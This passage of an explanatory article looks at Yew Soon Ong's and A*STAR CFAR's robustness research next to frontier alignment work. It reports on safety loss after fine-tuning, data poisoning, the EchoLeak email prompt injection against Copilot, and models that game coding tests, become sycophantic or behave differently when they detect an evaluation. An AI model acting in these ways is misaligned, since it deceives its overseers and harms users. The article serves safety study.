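| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Ordinary replay almost eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. That was useful for Llama, which had rarely complied with harmful requests, but it left Mistral complying with nearly half of them. Recovery usually means restoring a model's earlier behaviour, which makes it only as safe as it was before. Llama's last column is also harder to interpret, because the original model was so cautious that fine-tuning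 removed some excessive caution.

Changing the mix of safety examples gives some control over this trade-off. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave Mistral equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples while using both kinds of replay. Mistral's refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, while its compliance rate for harmful ones rose by 1 to 6 points. Replay barely reduced performance on the three tasks.

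They also checked whether developers could monitor safety by looking inside the model, which bears on CFAR's hope that understanding a model will help people build safeguards. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can keep this direction almost unchanged and still be unsafe, so measuring it can't replace testing what the model does. Distillation left Mistral's refusal direction nearly the same (a similarity of 0.976, where 1 means identical) but its harmful compliance at 46.7%, whereas ordinary replay changed the direction considerably (0.718) and cut compliance to 1.0%.

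Alssum and colleagues had compared several types of remedy a year earlier. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on a single task. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. EWC, the penalty described above, reduced this only to 44.8%. Distillation on stored safety examples reduced it to 0.5%, while the share of mathematics problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. EWC protected safety better on a programming task, reducing compliance from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model solved fewer than half as many problems as after ordinary fine-tuning.

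Distillation looks far better here than it did with Mistral in the later experiment. The most likely reason is that the two experiments preserved the behaviour of different models. Alssum and colleagues copied a model that had just been through safety training, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado copied the original Mistral with its faults.

Alssum and colleagues also studied data poisoning, a particular danger for a model that keeps learning because every update gives an attacker another chance to insert harmful data. They replaced a tenth of the mathematics examples with harmful requests and answers. Harmful compliance was then 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% after distillation on stored examples. With three tenths poisoned, distillation still held compliance to 4.8%. Another method, which stores no safety examples and tries to keep the model's internal outputs steady on the new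 data, did about as well with a tenth of the data poisoned (2.7%) but failed at a fifth (55.6%), so, as with the image defences, a good result against one strength of attack did not guarantee a good result against a slightly stronger one.

The best remedies work well on these tests, but the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The main test in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment also used direct requests, without the tricks people use to get round refusals. The size of the effect varies between models. In a further check on Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. These percentages can't be applied to frontier models, though frontier models probably also need new safety tests after each update.

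### The autonomous-vehicle project

Ong is also one of eight co-investigators on a project, led by Shuzhi Sam Ge of the National University of Singapore, to protect the vision systems of self-driving cars from attack. The Robust AI Grand Challenge funds the project. AI Singapore launched the challenge in December 2022 with DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation, and a directorate of the Ministry of Defence. AI Singapore chose three projects from seven proposals and announced the awards on 26 July 2023, according to its *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023). Each team could receive up to S$4 million over three years, and selected teams could then get up to S$5 million more to adapt their methods for civilian and military use. Zhen, a co-investigator, dates the project 2023 to 2025 in *grants*, a list of his funding.

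AI Singapore's *Robust AI Grand Challenge* was to design vision systems that recover "at least 80% of their original accuracy" after a physical attack on a deployed system, such as tape stuck on a stop sign. It covers three tasks: detecting objects, judging distance from a pair of cameras, and labelling each part of an image as road, pedestrian and so on. The target is modest for a safety-critical system. A detector that was right 95% of the time before an attack would pass with 76%. Average accuracy also gives no extra weight to fatal errors, so missing a child might count the same as missing a traffic cone.

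AI Singapore's *Development of Stable, Robust and Secure Intelligent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the team's plan to combine machine learning with generative AI and control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable. The system would adjust its own neural network in real time to counter an attack. The car would not have to wait for retraining, which would shorten the delay that makes recovery a doubtful form of safety. Testing would be harder, however, because the network on the road would no longer behave exactly like the one the engineers had tested. Control theory might help, since it can sometimes be used to prove that a changing system will stay within set limits.

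The team also planned "co-evolutionary" attacks. The name suggests a search in which attacks and defences improve against each other. This would fit Ong's background in evolutionary computation, although AI Singapore does not say who is responsible for which part. Another goal is efficient and trustworthy evaluation of robustness, which Ong had good reason to care about after JARN failed against AutoAttack.

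AI Singapore lists the benefits it expects from the project but no results, so its account does not show whether the team reached 80%. Published accounts of other work on vehicle robustness in Singapore report more progress. *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, by the A\*STAR scientist Zhang (2025), presents a test platform organised by the Ministry of Defence in slides headed "Resilient & Safe AI". The platform has at least 19 attacks and 13 defences, and includes physical trials. In one attack, a fake person makes a car slow down or brake on a bridge. In another, someone carries a printed patch over a crossing, and the car misjudges the distance. Zhang does not connect the platform with Ong's project or give figures for how well the defences worked.

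## Language models, agents and the comparison with frontier alignment, 2025 to 2026

Ong's attack papers and the autonomous-vehicle project concern systems that do one job, such as labelling pictures. Since 2025 he has also taken part in public discussions of language models and agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, for example by running code or sending emails. There is little public record of his part in these discussions, mainly a workshop he helped to steer and a lecture.

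### The 2025 workshop on responsible AI

Researchers from the United States, Southeast Asia and elsewhere met at AI Singapore on 29 and 30 April 2025 for a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation and AI Singapore. Ong sat on the three-person steering committee with Tsuhan Chen of the National University of Singapore and Michael Zeller of the investment company Temasek. The white paper, *2025 NSF US-Southeast Asia Regional Workshop on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, lists 44 participants and presents their "collective reflections". Like the 2023 report, it is a joint text, so no particular sentence can be attributed to Ong alone.

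The participants' most concrete proposal was to define each system's "working conditions", meaning the environments, inputs and tasks for which it is expected to be reliable. Independent bodies would certify the system for those conditions only, with a limited promise such as "99% accuracy within a constrained input space". For example, a certifier could approve the invented car classifier, which was right 95% of the time by day and 60% at night, for daytime driving only. This deals with distribution shift by restricting where people use the model, without improving the model. It works only if the car can detect dusk and then do something safe.

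Specifying the conditions under which a system is reliable works best for narrow systems. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so its developer can hardly list the inputs it handles reliably. The participants suggested that small models built for specific tasks may be more trustworthy than large general ones in healthcare, education and critical infrastructure. Where nobody can certify every possible output, they proposed certifying how developers build and maintain the system, including its training data, documentation and monitoring, though they accepted that a system certified this way could still fail.

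They also wanted regulation to depend on risk. A grammar checker would need little oversight, while systems for hiring or medical diagnosis would need licensing, testing and monitoring. Independent auditors would examine high-risk systems before release, and developers would report incidents, as airlines do. Developers would also have to describe intended and prohibited uses, much as drug makers do on labels. Academic projects would generally be exempt from certification unless their developers released them to the public at scale.

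The participants discussed alignment in more detail than Ong's study team had in 2023, when the team mentioned it in a phrase under "humane". They described reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They warned that one-off tests may miss "value drift", in which an agent's objectives gradually diverge from what people intended, and that existing tools cannot assess strategic deception. They were also wary of using one language model to judge another, since models with similar training data may share blind spots. They offered few remedies and called designing rewards that resist hacking an open research problem.

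### Ong's 2026 lecture

On 22 April 2026 Ong gave a lecture called "The AI Research Revolution" at Singapore Management University (SMU). According to SMU's published abstract, language models are speeding up research, making complex information easier to work with and opening knowledge to more people. The talk was also to consider the "challenges, limitations, and responsibilities" that come with growing use of AI, but the abstract doesn't specify them.

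The organisers had given the subject of trust to the other speaker, Xin Yao of Lingnan University in Hong Kong, who also specialises in evolutionary computation. Yao argued in his abstract that ethics is a crucial part of trustworthy AI, and that no single measure can fully capture fairness or explainability. He and Ong then sat on a panel together. Ong may have written little about risk in his abstract because of how the organisers divided the morning. He did not mention the loss of skills through over-reliance on AI, which the workshop participants had discussed at length and which would be an obvious "challenge" for a lecture on how people learn and think. The topic would also suit his joint professorship at Singapore's National Institute of Education, which A\*STAR lists in his current profile.

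General web and news searches found no statement by Ong himself on loss of control, deception, existential risk or regulation, but this does not show what he thinks about these topics.

### CFAR's work on agents

An unsigned list from A\*STAR CFAR now gives four research themes: "Agentic Super Intelligence", AI for science, "Ethical and Trustworthy AI", and optimisation. CFAR describes the first as agents that "continually improve to amplify human expertise", which is more modest than the usual meaning of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at any mental work. Under ethical and trustworthy AI, the centre promises safe and transparent systems that act responsibly. It does not explain how the two themes fit together, for instance who would retest an agent after it improved itself.

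Another unsigned page, A\*STAR CFAR's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, describes the work on agents in more detail, apparently under the theme's earlier name. CFAR wants agents with the "autonomy to set their own goals" and to plan over long periods. The page presents one project, MermaidFlow, as a safe way to design their work. Developers often split an agent's task into a workflow, in which one call to a language model might draft an answer and another might check it. MermaidFlow writes the workflow as a diagram in a notation called Mermaid, and a compiler rejects any diagram with a faulty structure. A search program then varies the diagrams to find better ones, keeping only valid ones. The search is evolutionary, like much of Ong's research, although the page doesn't name its developers.

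CFAR reports strong results on mathematics and programming tests, using a small language model at a cost of a few dollars. It describes its search as "safety-constrained", but this means only that the workflow stays well formed, so a workflow for sending fraudulent emails could meet the constraint.

A second project on the page is closer to alignment, though CFAR doesn't present it that way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward, but it is often difficult to write down a reward that captures what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers from experts' behavior what reward they seem to be pursuing. CFAR uses it to find varied and effective strategies for tasks where nobody can specify the reward directly. The inferred reward can still be wrong, because the same demonstrations may fit several different goals.

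### The Singapore Consensus

The main statement of concerns about frontier models in Singapore came from a different group. On 26 April 2025, three days before Ong's workshop, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sorts these priorities into three areas. Risk assessment covers how likely and severe a harm is, and includes tests for dangerous abilities. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary. The areas are meant as layers of defence, so that one may still work when another fails.

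After a second meeting in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth area, societal resilience, because rising misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They also described loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems were not capable enough for this to happen, but saw growing evidence of the relevant abilities. Singapore's digital minister, Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, mentioned loss of control among the security problems that might follow cyberattacks.

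Yew Soon Ong is not listed as a contributor to either edition. The Ongs listed are Luke Ong, who helped plan both, and Ong Chen Hui of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Two members of Yew Soon Ong's 2023 study team, Cheston Tan and Bryan Low, contributed in 2025, and Low contributed again in 2026. The lists record people who took part in the meetings, so Yew Soon Ong's absence does not show that he disagrees.

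Casper and Mindermann excluded narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which are the main safety example in Ong and CFAR's work. They argued that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems high in all three are the hardest to align or control. A future car that drove better than any person would be autonomous and highly intelligent at driving, but they considered the risk of losing control of it negligible because it could do nothing else. By the same reasoning, the general-purpose agents that CFAR hopes to build would need much more attention.

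### When robustness helps with alignment

The two approaches overlap. Casper and Mindermann call a system robust if it continues to behave as intended when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and they include better adversarial training among their research priorities. But someone must still get the intention right. Engineers distinguish between *verification*, which asks whether they built the system correctly, and *validation*, which asks whether they built the right system. Ong's attack papers belong to verification, as the formula for adversarial training makes clear:

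$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the attack, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the resulting loss low. Training treats the answer $y$ as correct, so if $y$ is wrong, the network learns to give the wrong answer even under attack. Even with correct values of $y$, a robust model trained on the pneumonia records could have rated asthma as protective.

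Suppose a company trains a robotic agent to put rubbish into office bins. If the robot mistakes a laptop for a cardboard box in dim light, it has lost skill under a distribution shift. Ong's work addresses this sort of failure.

Suppose every bin in the training offices stood beside a door. The robot may have learned to take rubbish to doors. In an office where the bin is by the window, it picks up each item, steers round the furniture and drops everything at the door. This is a distribution shift too, but the robot has kept its skill and is pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Training the robot with bins in many different places would probably fix this, so methods for handling distribution shift can improve alignment. But the developers have to think of the problem first. A warning system for unfamiliar inputs might not help, since the robot has seen plenty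 of doors, windows and bins, and only their arrangement is new.

The company could also choose the wrong reward. If it rewards the robot for the weight of rubbish it puts into bins, the robot can earn more reward by tipping a full bin onto the floor and filling it again. It would do this even in the original office, in good light and with no attacker present. Training in more varied offices would not solve the problem, because the reward would be wrong in all of them, and a more robust robot would tip out the bins in more conditions, such as at night.

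Language models already show this kind of fault. Casper and Mindermann describe chatbots that learned to pander to users' opinions because training rewarded answers users approved of. In another case, a model looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

Some models can also detect a test and change their behaviour because of it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, saw so many signs of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The problem resembles the backdoors that Chan and Ong tried to remove in 2019. Their method is unlikely to work on this problem without changes, because it relied on a fixed trigger and a language model might detect a test from almost anything in its instructions or surroundings.

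### Why ordinary tests can miss cheating

Suppose a company gives two coding agents the same 1,000 tasks, and each agent's code passes the automatic tests in 900 of them. The first agent solved all 900, but the second solved only 600 and cheated in the other 300 by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A score based only on passed tests would be the same for both. Accuracy under attack, the usual measure in Ong's papers, would not reveal the difference either, because the second agent cheats without being attacked.

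Even a low rate of cheating would matter at scale. An agent that cheated in 1% of runs would cheat about 100 times a day if the company ran it 10,000 times a day. The rate might be higher in use than in testing if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

Counting the cases would not show why the second agent cheated. Training may have rewarded similar tricks, as it did for the robot that tips out bins, or the agent may have behaved well in training and cheated only on unfamiliar tasks. The first problem needs a better reward, while more varied training tasks might fix the second.

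### Which failures matter most now?

A defender of Ong's priorities could reply that most deployed systems still fail in the ways his work addresses. Casper and Mindermann report that people in one large competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. They also report that developers' work on robustness has made these safeguards much harder to break, though determined attackers still succeed.

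Agents give attackers new openings. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. In this attack, a type of prompt injection, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant might then expose private data without the user clicking on anything. As with an adversarial example, the attacker controls part of the input, but prompt injection is harder to defend against in one respect, because the usual defences for images assume small changes to each pixel and someone writing an email has no such limit.

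Agents also make ordinary mistakes, and long tasks give them more chances to err. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). An agent that notices and repairs its errors will do better, but Qi and colleagues warn that a small early error can lead to serious actions later. Casper and Mindermann also cite consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and their reliability on real tasks.

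This evidence shows that robustness remains a serious problem, but not that it accounts for most failures. The 60,000 successful attacks came from people who were trying to break the systems, so they don't measure how often the systems fail in normal use. Some of the worst misuse, such as making sexual deepfakes with openly available models, may need no attack if the model has no effective safeguards. Wrong objectives are also already harming people. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that a version of GPT-4o was excessively agreeable. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, and they did not have to trick it or give it strange inputs.

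With agents, the distinction also matters less to the person affected. An agent hijacked by an email uses its skill for the attacker's purpose, so even an agent that began with the right goal can do what its user never wanted. Some protections work in either case. Qi and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running its tools in a closed environment and checking its plans against fixed limits before it acts. An agent that cannot send files outside the company will not leak them that way, whether the cause is an attacker or a badly chosen reward.
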